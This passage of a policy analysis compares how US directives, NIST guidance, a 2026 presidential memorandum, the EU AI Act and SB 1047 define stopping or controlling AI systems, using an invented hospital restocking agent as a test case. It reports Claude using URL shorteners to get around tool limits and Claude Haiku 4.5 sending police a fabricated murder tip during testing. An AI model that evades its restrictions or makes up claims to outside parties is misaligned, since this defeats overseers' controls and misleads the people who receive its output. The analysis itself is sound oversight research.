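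Nothing in those instructions concerns shutdown, and Manage 2.4 mentions none of the three subjects. Govern 3.2, which covers people's roles in overseeing AI, is more likely to be affected because it belongs to a category whose heading begins "Workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility". NIST could rewrite the heading and leave the item as it is, but if it deletes the whole category, the item will disappear unless someone moves it.

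NIST supplements the framework with profiles, which apply it to a particular technology or sector. It released one for generative AI in July 2024. Profiles don't amend the framework, so the wording of Manage 2.4 stayed the same.

The critical infrastructure profile that NIST proposed in April 2026 may shift the emphasis back toward machines. Sheh and Stanley write about fail-safe operation and about systems that lose functions gradually while alerting human supervisors, though they do not use the phrase "supersede, disengage, or deactivate". Their examples include AI agents that respond to cyberattacks on their own, within tested and verified guardrails. The profile is also meant to help operators communicate their requirements to developers and suppliers. A power company could use it to specify how a control system must behave when it fails, which is much easier to test than whether staff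 understand their responsibilities.

NIST is still working on organizational governance, however. In October 2026 it opened a draft on technology risk for comment until December 7. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) explains that the draft puts AI alongside cybersecurity, privacy and other risks that senior leaders should oversee together. The draft builds on the Govern function of NIST's separate cybersecurity framework.

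The clearest new language on stopping AI agents came that same month, outside the profiles. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which NIST wrote with the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, recommends mechanisms to "rapidly block, contain, or terminate agent activity". It also recommends testing the controls before deployment and holding incident drills. The practices are voluntary and mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, so a hospital with a sepsis program would probably never consult them.

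## The June 2026 presidential memorandum: controllable by whom?

NIST leaves each organization to decide who may shut down its AI systems. In early 2026 the Defense Department and one of its suppliers fell out over how much say a company should keep over the AI it sells to the military. In June a presidential memorandum settled that question in the government's favor, at least as policy.

### The January strategy

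Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued the department's new AI strategy on January 9, 2026. Its section on Responsible AI includes the slogan "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Unlike the program begun in 2021, this section sets out which models the department may buy. They must have no ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers and no usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) notes that the six-page document omits the ethical principles.

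The strategy gave the department 180 days, until July 8, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Suppliers often sell AI under terms that forbid particular uses, and the new language would instead let the military use a model for anything the law allows. The department never adopted "meaningful human control", the higher standard that Defense One warned this language would replace. A contract with a supplier also doesn't release officers from the department's own rules, including the weapons directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment".

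The strategy's Barrier Removal Board could affect those rules more directly. According to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, the board meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. The "blockers" it is supposed to clear include testing, certification and security authorizations. The "governable" principle rests on a secretary's memorandum and a directive, so the board could apparently waive it for a particular project. A main buying criterion under the strategy is whether suppliers can deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release, which leaves little time to test a shutdown procedure.

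### The dispute over Claude

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, resisted the new terms. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had spoken at the Pittsburgh workshop in 2016. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts the dispute. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic's terms for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two.

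Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

Hegseth held that the department must have unrestricted access to the models for every lawful purpose, and that Anthropic was trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation. He later added that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two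 limits.

On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. The company refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label that can exclude a supplier from sensitive government systems. Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes.

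The courts have reached different results so far:

- On August 27 the district court in California set aside the designation under the older statute, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary". The judge found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, though she noted that the department is free to choose its AI suppliers.
- On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. It rests on a broader 2018 law, which the majority read as covering a supplier with no bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as writing that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

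Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the second case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse thought the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because since 2018 it had reversed several panel rulings that had favored the executive branch (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

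### Whether the company had an off switch

Both courts considered whether Anthropic could stop Claude once the military was using it. The evidence before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California was that it could not. Once Anthropic delivers a model to the department or one of its contractors, it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model or see what users type into it. The delivered model doesn't change by itself. To alter its behavior, Anthropic has to train a new model, which cloud providers and the department test before operational use. Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing its two usage limits. By the time of the ruling, the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a back door.

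The appeals court's majority found a risk without relying on a back door. It reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and that the department cannot keep using old versions forever. Judge Henderson dissented because she read the statute as aimed at deception and subversion, and she did not think a contractor openly enforcing its own terms was either.

A hidden switch could halt a system during a battle without warning. Control through training is slower, and the department has a chance to test a new version before relying on it. But testers may miss a behavior that appears only in rare circumstances, so the majority's concern remains. That concern applies to every supplier that trains its own models, though. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and argued instead that it could not trust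 Anthropic.

### What "controllable" requires

Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on June 5, 2026, while both cases were pending. It doesn't name Anthropic, but Jack Shanahan, the general who had explained the 2020 principles to reporters, saw "no other interpretation" than that it came from the dispute (Freedberg 2026, *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*). The memorandum covers the "national security enterprise", meaning the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role.

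Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), these agencies must assure that all the AI they adopt is designed to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Unlike the authors of the 2016 report, the drafters defined their adjectives, or rather the matching nouns. Suppose the Air Force uses a program to plan cargo flights:

- **Reliability** is the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. The program produces flyable routes in ordinary weather.
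- **Robustness** is the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended operating conditions. The routes are still usable when a volcano closes half the airspace.
- **Steerability** is the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues given objectives. Planners can make the program favor saving fuel over saving time.
- **Controllability** is the ability to monitor a system's "operation and outcomes" and "take corrective action as needed". Someone can see that flights keep arriving with too little fuel, and can do something about it.

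Controllability is the closest of the four to the Defense Department's 2020 principle:

| | "Governable" (2020) | "Controllable" (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | The Defense Department | The national security enterprise |
| What to watch for | Unintended consequences | Operation and outcomes |
| What to be able to do | Disengage or deactivate | Take corrective action |
| When to do it | When a system shows unintended behavior | "As needed" |

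"Corrective action" is a much broader term than "disengage or deactivate". It can include switching a system off, retraining it, limiting its use or going back to an earlier version. For the cargo program this is an improvement, because planners would rather correct the fuel estimates than lose the program. For weapons it may be worse. The 2020 principle, read literally, rules out a missile that nobody can contact after launch and that has no cut-off of its own. Under the 2026 definition, the department could argue that it monitors outcomes by studying where the missiles land, and takes corrective action by changing the software before the next launch. A strict reviewer might answer that this corrects the design but leaves the missile in the air uncontrolled, and the definition doesn't settle which of them is right.

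The memorandum explicitly requires monitoring of outcomes of every kind, whereas the 2020 principle only implied some monitoring by requiring an ability to detect unintended consequences. A timer that ends an attack after 20 minutes would therefore no longer be enough by itself. However, a second program could do both the monitoring and the correcting, so a system can be controllable without a human override.

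The missing trigger also has an advantage, because the 2026 definition covers the jamming system that works as designed but provokes an adversary into firing, a case the 2020 trigger missed. The provocation is an outcome that somebody might well need to correct. But "as needed" doesn't specify who judges the need or by what standard. If an operator watched the adversary's radars switch on and did nothing, an investigator could hardly show from this text alone that the operator should have acted.

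Steerability has no close counterpart in the 2020 principle, and it may be the hardest of the four for an agency to secure on its own. The company that trains a model has by far the most influence over its internal behavior. Customers can usually write instructions for the model, and sometimes train it further, but they can't be sure that this overrides the company's training. Agencies therefore depend on suppliers for most of their steerability.

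The memorandum also made research on all four properties a priority, subject to funding. This is sensible, but it suggests that the administration did not think engineers could already guarantee the properties that "all" adopted AI must be designed to have.

The memorandum requires "rigorous" testing, and it gave defense and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard test methods for review. These tests would supply evidence of compliance, one of the things the "governable" principle lacked. The memorandum states no consequence for an agency that fields an uncontrollable system, but a company whose conduct is repeatedly inconsistent with the policy can lose its contracts, including subcontracts. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year and must report each one to two of the president's advisers.

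Accountability is a separate pillar of the memorandum, much as it was a separate principle in 2020. It makes commanders and agency heads accountable for obligations on free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties, but not expressly for whether a system is controllable.

### What the memorandum replaced

The same document rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden had signed in October 2024, and its associated guidance. A framework in that guidance for governing AI in national security systems was more specific about the role of people. It barred agencies from using AI to remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. For high-impact uses of AI, agencies had to train operators, ensure appropriate human consideration or oversight of decisions based on AI, and make clear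 who was accountable for them.

The 2026 memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons, and it has no general requirement that people oversee decisions based on AI, although it criticizes America's competitors for using AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". Separate nuclear policies may still require a human decision. The classified annex that the memorandum ordered could also contain such a rule.

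According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the Biden memorandum had burdened the use of AI with "ideological mandates" and encouraged dependence on single suppliers. Small Wars Journal (2026) found that the new memorandum kept the earlier language on human accountability and civil liberties but dropped the layers of review before deployment.

Outside observers disagreed about the memorandum's overall direction. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) called the memorandum's treatment of constitutional rights "lip service." Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, thought its testing requirements and ban on unlawful surveillance made it more cautious than the administration's earlier policy. Both can be right, because Klare compared the memorandum with the hands-off approach of 2025, while the guardrails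 it removed date from 2024. At least in its public text, the memorandum clearly loosens human oversight compared with 2024.

### Who may stop a system

The memorandum's most original clause is about suppliers. It requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary is able to prevent the use of an AI system that American personnel depend on for their missions, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval".

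The earlier texts concerned whether someone or something could stop a system. This clause restricts who may stop one, on the assumption that stopping it is possible. It neither limits nor guarantees the government's own power to switch a system off, so an agency that removed a supplier's remote switch without installing its own would comply with this clause while making the system harder to stop.

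The grammar leaves it unclear which actions the words about knowledge and approval cover. If they cover only modifying a system, a supplier could not have the capability to disable one even with permission. The White House's summary of the clause applied them to disabling and degrading as well. Under that reading, which is more practical, a supplier could presumably keep an emergency switch but use it only after an official agrees.

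The word "capability" creates another difficulty, because a contract can forbid a company to switch off a model running on the company's servers but can't remove its ability to do so. The agency could run its own copy of the model, as the department did with Claude through its contractors, but it may then depend on a commercial cloud provider that could also shut the model down. Taken literally, the clause might require government-owned computers for every important system. Agencies will more likely settle for contracts, separate copies and a second supplier.

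It is also uncertain whether a model's refusal counts as the company preventing its use. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used an ordinary commercial version of Claude. Nobody had disabled anything, but the model declined some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. If a company trains a model to decline certain lawful military tasks, an official could say that the company has the capability to "prevent use" of it, and the company could reply that the system works as delivered.

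The first argument for the clause is that soldiers who plan around a tool in combat can be in danger if it stops without warning, whatever the reason. If a medical evacuation depends on software that picks landing sites, a supplier who suspends the software over a contract dispute might cause deaths within the hour. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that uncertainty is itself a harm when the supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful military uses. An enemy could also steal a remote switch, which is a good reason to avoid one even if everybody trusts the supplier.

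A second reason is the chain of command, which the memorandum defines as the designated succession of individuals who exercise authority, direction and control to accomplish a lawful objective. Voters can remove a president, and a president can remove a commander, but neither can remove the chief executive of a software company. If someone must decide during an operation whether a system should stop, there is a strong case that it should be someone in that chain.

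This argument is stronger against a company that can halt a system than against one that sets limits before the sale. A department can see a contractual limit in advance and buy elsewhere if it objects. Anthropic's two limits were of this kind, although the real-time call that Michael described would have come closer to a role in operations. The district court found no evidence that the company had sought any such role beyond its usage policies.

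The main argument against the clause is that a system's maker may be the first to see a fault. Amodei told the department that Anthropic's proposed limits came from its understanding of how its models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes". A maker also hears from other customers. For example, a shipping company might discover that a model sometimes reads southern latitudes as northern ones while an Army unit is using the same model to plan supply drops. The maker could correct its commercial service at once, but it would have to find an official with the authority to approve a shutdown of the Army's copy, and the drops would continue in the meantime.

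The government may be poorly placed to notice such a fault on its own. In its 2022 trial, the Defense Innovation Unit found that the department often depended on vendors for monitoring. If that is still true, the people best able to recognize a failure will often not be allowed to act on it. At the appeals court's hearing in May, Judge Katsas said that "the model is still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. He was supporting the department's caution about its supplier, but users also have more need of the maker's knowledge when a model is unpredictable.

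Still, this objection supports a maker's duty to warn more than a right to switch the model off. A maker that cannot see how soldiers are using a model doesn't know what would happen if the model stopped. Halting the supply drops might leave a unit without water, and an officer can weigh that against the risk of a drop in the wrong place. In emergencies that last seconds, a distant maker would be too slow to help.

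A contract could address both concerns. It could name a duty officer who can approve a shutdown at any time, require the supplier to report any serious fault within an hour, and have the supplier and the officer rehearse the call. The memorandum permits such terms but does not require them. It defines "AI incident response", which covers detecting malfunctions and recovering from them, but never uses the term in its public provisions. Its planned partnerships with AI companies are for protecting the technology from theft and attack, though the partners might also use them to share information about faults.

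### Rules issued since June

The memorandum's effect depends heavily on documents that others had to write. The Committee on National Security Systems and the budget director had 90 days, until September 3, to issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems. The weapons directive was due for an update by the same date. The AI policy is supposed to follow the civilian rules in M-25-21 as closely as appropriate, so it could adopt their requirement for human intervention and a fail-safe, along with its qualifiers.

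The president released a related cybersecurity policy that June. Edwards (2026), in *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*, reported that the president had re-established the committee and made the director of the National Security Agency the national manager for these systems. The committee still owed a separate AI policy, and it is unclear whether the committee met its September deadline.

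The standard test methods were due for White House review on October 3, and officials need to publish them only "where appropriate". Suppliers with security clearances may therefore learn well before the public what a controllable system has to do in a test.

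## One system under every text, and what the vagueness cost

The documents use different words for different kinds of system, so the easiest way to compare them is to apply each document to the same invented example.

A hospital uses an AI agent to restock its wards. The agent reads the stock counts and orders more of any listed item that falls below a set minimum, usually about 20 orders a night. At 1 a.m. one night, after a faulty software update, it starts ordering items that are already on the shelves, placing one order every two seconds.

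The hospital's monitoring software raises an alert after 10 minutes, by which time the agent has placed 300 orders. The manager on call needs another 20 minutes to wake up, log in, work out what is happening and switch the agent off. In that time it places 600 more, for a total of 900.

Now suppose the purchasing system refuses every order after the fiftieth in one night. The agent reaches that number in 100 seconds, while the manager is still asleep. But after a train crash the hospital might need 80 orders before morning, so somebody has to be able to raise the cap.

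Neither kind of stop cancels orders already sent. If a clerk needs three minutes to cancel each one, 50 orders take two and a half hours and 900 take 45 hours. The hospital therefore needs both a cap that stops the agent in time and a person to reverse what it did.

The cap also has to be somewhere the agent can't get around it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its model Claude used URL shorteners to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. An agent whose cap is only in its instructions might similarly split its orders between two accounts. A cap in the purchasing system is safer if the agent can't change that system's settings.

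### If the hospital is military

The Defense Department's 2020 principle covers the agent, and both designs seem to satisfy its clause on stopping a system. The cap takes the agent off its task, and the manager can switch it off. The clause has no time limit, so it doesn't matter that the manager does so 850 orders later. A strict reviewer could object that the department must also "avoid unintended consequences", but the principle doesn't specify how many unwanted orders are too many.

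The weapons directive doesn't apply to a supply agent. The Responsible AI toolkit would prompt the hospital to name the person who decides whether to deactivate the agent, but using the toolkit is voluntary.

The June 2026 presidential memorandum also applies, and it requires somewhat more. The hospital must be able to monitor the agent's "operation and outcomes", which a cap alone does not do. If the agent ordered the wrong strength of a drug 40 times, it would stay under the cap, so the hospital would need another way to detect the error.

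### If the hospital is civilian

Executive Order 13960 applies in a Department of Veterans Affairs hospital. Its verb "supersede" fits this case well, because the wards still need supplies and a clerk or the old reordering software can take over the ordering. But the order only recommends having a mechanism for superseding the system.

The budget office's 2025 memorandum is stricter if the agent counts as high-impact. An official could reasonably decide that ordering gloves does not significantly affect anyone's safety, while ordering blood thinners might. If the official decides that the agent isn't high-impact, the memorandum doesn't require a fail-safe or the other minimum practices. Otherwise the hospital needs a fail-safe, unless it can argue that one is impracticable or inconsistent with its existing practices.

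None of these orders and memorandums binds a private hospital. The hospital may choose to follow the NIST framework, which would at least require the manager on call to know that stopping the agent is part of the job.

### If the vendor wants to stop the agent

Suppose the vendor sees the same fault at several customers and recognizes it after one minute, when the hospital's agent has placed 30 orders. If the vendor can suspend the agent at once, the agent stops at 30 orders. For a private or Veterans Affairs hospital, whether the vendor can do this depends mainly on the contract.

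At a military hospital, the June 2026 memorandum's clause on suppliers may forbid the vendor from shutting down the agent without the government's knowledge and approval. If the vendor needs 20 minutes to find an official who can approve a shutdown, the agent will have placed 630 orders by then.

The clause covers only systems that personnel depend on for their missions, and it is debatable whether any mission depends on an agent that restocks gloves. The shelves probably hold several days of supplies, so a mistaken suspension would do little harm, unlike the sudden loss of software that picks landing sites for medical evacuations. The clause doesn't account for this difference, but a contract could authorize the vendor in advance to suspend the agent after 50 orders in one night. The suspension would then arguably have the government's knowledge and approval.

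### The five questions side by side

The table gives each text's answers, with the hospitals it covers in the first column.

| Text | Who must act? | What ability? | What triggers its use? | What evidence? | What follows from a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House report, 2016 (any hospital, as advice) | Practitioners | Not stated | Not stated | None | Nothing |
| Defense Innovation Board, 2019 (military, as a proposal) | Nobody named | Human or automated disengagement or deactivation | Unintended behavior | None | Nothing |
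| Defense Department principle, 2020 (military) | The department | Disengage or deactivate | Unintended behavior | Safety tests, under a separate principle | Not stated |
| Executive Order 13960, 2020 (federal civilian) | Agencies | Supersede, disengage or deactivate ("should") | Results inconsistent with intended use or the order | Tests, audits, inventory | A plan to fix or retire the agent |
| Weapons directive, 2023 (no hospital) | Named officials | Judgment over force; ending an attack or seeking input | Leaving the limits set for the attack | Tests and, for most autonomous weapons, senior review | The weapon stays out of use |
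| NIST framework, 2023 (any that adopts it) | The organization | The order's three actions, with assigned responsibilities | Results inconsistent with intended use | Optional records | Nothing, unless a contract adds it |
| Budget office memorandum, 2025 (federal, if high-impact) | The agency | Suitable human intervention, and a fail-safe when practicable | Missing practices or poor performance | Signed impact assessment | The agency stops using the agent |
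| Presidential memorandum, June 2026 (military) | National security agencies | Monitor and correct | "As needed" | Standard tests, still to come | Not stated for the hospital; a vendor can lose contracts |

No text sets a maximum number of orders or seconds. The weapons directive, which has the most complete answers, doesn't apply to the agent.

### The case for broad wording

No single number would suit every system. A cap of 50 orders works for this hospital, but a surgical robot may have to stop within a fraction of a second, while a weather satellite may have to wait until it next passes a ground station. American diplomats in Geneva defended the word "appropriate" on similar grounds. These differences are a good reason not to write "50" into a presidential order, but an order could still require each agency to choose a number for each system, record it and test it.

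The Defense Innovation Board could have taken this approach in 2019. Instead, in footnote 85, it based the standard for every system on weapons that nobody can call back. The entry for an artillery shell would read "cannot be stopped after firing", and the entry for the supply agent would read "50 orders".

Technology also changes, but this is mostly an argument against prescribing equipment. The 2016 report discussed cleaning robots and photo captions, and "governable" is broad enough to also cover an agent that shops overnight. A rule requiring a red button on the casing would make no sense for software that has no casing. A requirement to stop within two minutes, however, means the same thing for a robot built in 2016 as for an agent built in 2026.

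Testing raises a harder problem. Morgan Dwyer pointed out in the 2019 CSIS commentary that defining requirements and testing against them currently depends on some certainty and predictability, which AI systems often lack. It is therefore hard to test in advance for every way the agent might misbehave. The off switch is easier to test, because a tester doesn't need to predict what the agent would have ordered next to check that orders stop when the manager presses the switch.

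Finally, broad words are easier to agree on. The softer wording of the 2023 Political Declaration, for instance, may have helped it gain endorsements. An early agreement can be worth having if a later text fills in the details, but otherwise each party keeps its own interpretation. *The lack of a shared lexicon is undermining responsible AI-military integration* (Warner and Romansky, 2026) argues for a common way to talk about military AI across services, agencies and the world. After ten years, "governable" still has no shared meaning, at least on whether a person must be able to stop a system.

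### What the missing details cost

Four omissions matter most in the hospital:

- **No threshold for "unintended".** Nobody would defend 900 unwanted orders. But if the agent placed 26 orders on a quiet night, six of them for items with full shelves, two reviewers could disagree about whether anything had gone wrong. The hospital could set its alert at 25 orders or at 500 and claim to have followed the principle either way.
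- **No time limit.** A stop after 100 seconds and a stop after half an hour both count as "the ability to disengage or deactivate". A hospital that spends money on the faster one gets no credit for it.
- **No test of the stop.** Perhaps the off switch prevents the agent from creating new orders, but 400 are already waiting in the purchasing system, which keeps sending them. The manager would go back to bed believing the problem was solved. A ten-minute drill would have exposed the fault.
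- **No penalty.** If the hospital never builds a stop, the 2020 principle doesn't specify what happens to the agent or to whoever approved it.

The last omission, the lack of a penalty, differs from the others because the precision of a text doesn't determine what penalty it carries. Newer promises in the United States also lack a penalty. *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the leaders of AI companies signed an agreement in September 2026 to police themselves, which President Trump called "morally binding".

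### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is more exact. Article 14 requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- disregard, override or reverse its output;
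- interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

This combines a human override with a means of stopping the system, whereas most of the American texts accept one of several options. Another article requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

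Article 14 is most specific about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it, which an inspector can check. Elsewhere the article uses words like "effectively" and "appropriate and proportionate", and it sets no maximum time for stopping a system.

Companies do not have to comply yet. Under amendments adopted in 2026, the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems take effect on December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the date for AI in products such as medical devices as August 2028. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* listed human oversight among the obligations the original proposal would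 postpone.

The objection behind the delay was mostly about cost and readiness. *Council gives final green light to simplify and streamline rules* (Council of the European Union, 2026) presented the amendments as part of a campaign to reduce administrative burdens on business, especially smaller companies. The technical standards that would show companies how to comply were also late. The delay therefore supports one argument for broad wording, since a legislature can require a safe stop well before engineers agree on how to test one.

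Skeptics of human oversight have a different objection, that people who watch a mostly reliable machine come to trust it too much. Article 14 requires overseers to remain aware of this tendency, which it calls "automation bias". But awareness may not help much at 1 a.m. The hospital could give its manager an excellent stop button and still receive 900 orders, so the article would work better if it explicitly required automatic limits wherever people are too slow.

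The European rule would probably not cover the supply agent anyway, because the act does not list ordering stock as a high-risk use and exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes. The rule is more precise than the American one, but it applies to a narrower set of systems and excludes the weapons for which the Defense Department wrote much of its own rule.

### The "full shutdown" in SB 1047

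California came close to enacting another precise rule in 2024. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) would have required developers of the largest models, before they began training, to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown." The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 1047* (2024), opens with a warning from current and former employees of AI companies about losing control of autonomous systems. The state Senate had passed the bill 32 to 1.

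In the final version, a full shutdown meant ending the operation of any of the following:

1. the training of a covered model;
2. a covered model that the developer controls;
3. all modified versions of the model that the developer controls.

This definition is more specific than "deactivate." It covers models still in training and modified versions, so a developer could not switch off the original and leave a variant running. It also specifies whose copies are covered.

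The bill left "promptly" undefined and required the developer to describe, in a written safety protocol, the circumstances that would call for a shutdown. This is close to the approach suggested above for the hospital, in which the law requires a threshold and the person who knows the system chooses it. Developers also had to consider that a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. The law firm Pillsbury reported that the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations.

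Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote to lawmakers that the bill would endanger the open-source models small businesses rely on and would depend "on standards that do not exist", according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a research body of the Council of Europe. The second complaint has some merit, because a developer could not be sure what a court would accept as prompt.

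The worry about open-source models was that a developer cannot switch off copies other people have downloaded. The shutdown requirement largely answered this because it covered only copies "controlled by a developer", but that meant a dangerous copy on somebody else's computer would keep running. Brookings found that some disputes about the bill came from misrepresentations of its text, so precise wording did not prevent misunderstanding.

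Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected mainly that it covered models according to their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, and could give the public a false sense of security while smaller models escaped it. This objection did not address the bill's definition of a shutdown. A hospital agent built on a small, cheap model would have fallen outside the bill, and a full shutdown of a large model would have been far too broad a response to one hospital's surplus of gloves.

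### The false police tip

Every remedy so far depends on someone or something detecting the problem. An incident in the summer of 2026 shows that this can take a long time.

Anthropic had set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. On July 18 the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page contained no description. The model left the name and contact fields empty.

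Anthropic discovered the submission on September 28, 72 days after it was made. The police department says the company told it nine days later, on October 7; Anthropic says it did so on October 8. The department called the delay "unacceptable". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that when officers then searched the site's records, they found that the tip had been marked as spam and never forwarded. The spam filter thus contained the damage before anyone involved knew there was a problem. Officials did not explain why the tip went to spam.

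None of the government texts bound Anthropic during its own test, but the test is a useful check on their wording. Anthropic could presumably have halted the run at any time, so the model would have met a requirement for "the ability to disengage or deactivate", but that ability didn't help because nobody knew there was a reason to use it. The 2020 principle also requires the ability to "detect" unintended consequences, but it sets no time limit, so a search that succeeds after 72 days still counts as detection.

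The hospital's cap would not have helped either, because a limit on quantity catches an agent that does too much, and here the problem was a single submission. Such a case can only be stopped before the agent acts, for example by a filter that holds any form addressed to the police until a person approves it.

The instructions were partly to blame. Hutchinson reports that Anthropic had forbidden the model to buy things, open accounts, log in, give out personal data or submit "anything destructive", but had not forbidden it to submit forms. A program could easily have checked for a purchase or a new account, but "destructive", like "unintended", requires judgment. A polite note offering information doesn't look destructive unless the reader knows it is false. A ban on submitting forms would have been clearer to the model and much easier for a monitor to enforce.

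Clear instructions would probably not have been enough, though. Anthropic attributed most of the behaviors in its report to "persistence", meaning the model works around a restriction instead of stopping. It turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". It also built tools that, by its own account, blocked all the cases it had described in testing. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the disclosure but told TechCrunch that it showed the need for independent verification.

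### What vagueness caused, and what it didn't

Vague wording may not explain every failure of the past ten years. A fair test is to imagine a more exact sentence in the same document, with the same staff and budget, and ask whether the result would have been different.

More precise wording would clearly have helped in some cases. News outlets and analysts reached opposite conclusions about whether the Defense Innovation Board had required a human off switch, and one more clause would have settled the matter. A clause would also have settled whether a missile that only a timer can stop should need an operator's control as well, which is unclear from the word "governable" alone.

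Other failures happened under exact instructions. The duty to publish a yearly AI inventory left little room for interpretation, yet the Small Business Administration went years without publishing one. The update to the weapons directive had a fixed deadline, but no new version has appeared in public. Better drafting could hardly have helped in either case, because no one had both the power and the inclination to enforce the instructions.

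Staffing is a separate problem, as the empty posts in the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division show. The projects in GAO's survey that lacked matching requirements may have needed advice more than a better definition.

The causes also interact, so it is hard to say exactly how much each contributed. An office with three people can check a log entry such as "cap of 50 orders, tested March 3, stopped after 100 seconds" in a few minutes. To check whether the same agent is "governable", they would have to study it, interview its operators and defend their judgment against a hospital that disagreed. Vague wording makes a shortage of inspectors worse. The same problem affects the classification of AI as high-impact. Agencies can use the loose phrase "principal basis" to decide that the minimum practices don't apply to a system, and the budget office sees their reasoning only if it asks.

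Exact rules also give opponents something definite to attack. The European Union postponed Article 14, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, and the budget office soon replaced its strict 2024 memorandum. The Defense Department's short 2020 principle has survived two changes of president, perhaps because it requires so little. But each of the stricter texts also had political opponents for reasons unrelated to its wording, and the weapons directive, which is more exact than the principle, has been in force since 2012. Its exemptions and waivers may have helped it last, and a rule for supply agents could include similar ones and still require the hospital to time its off switch.
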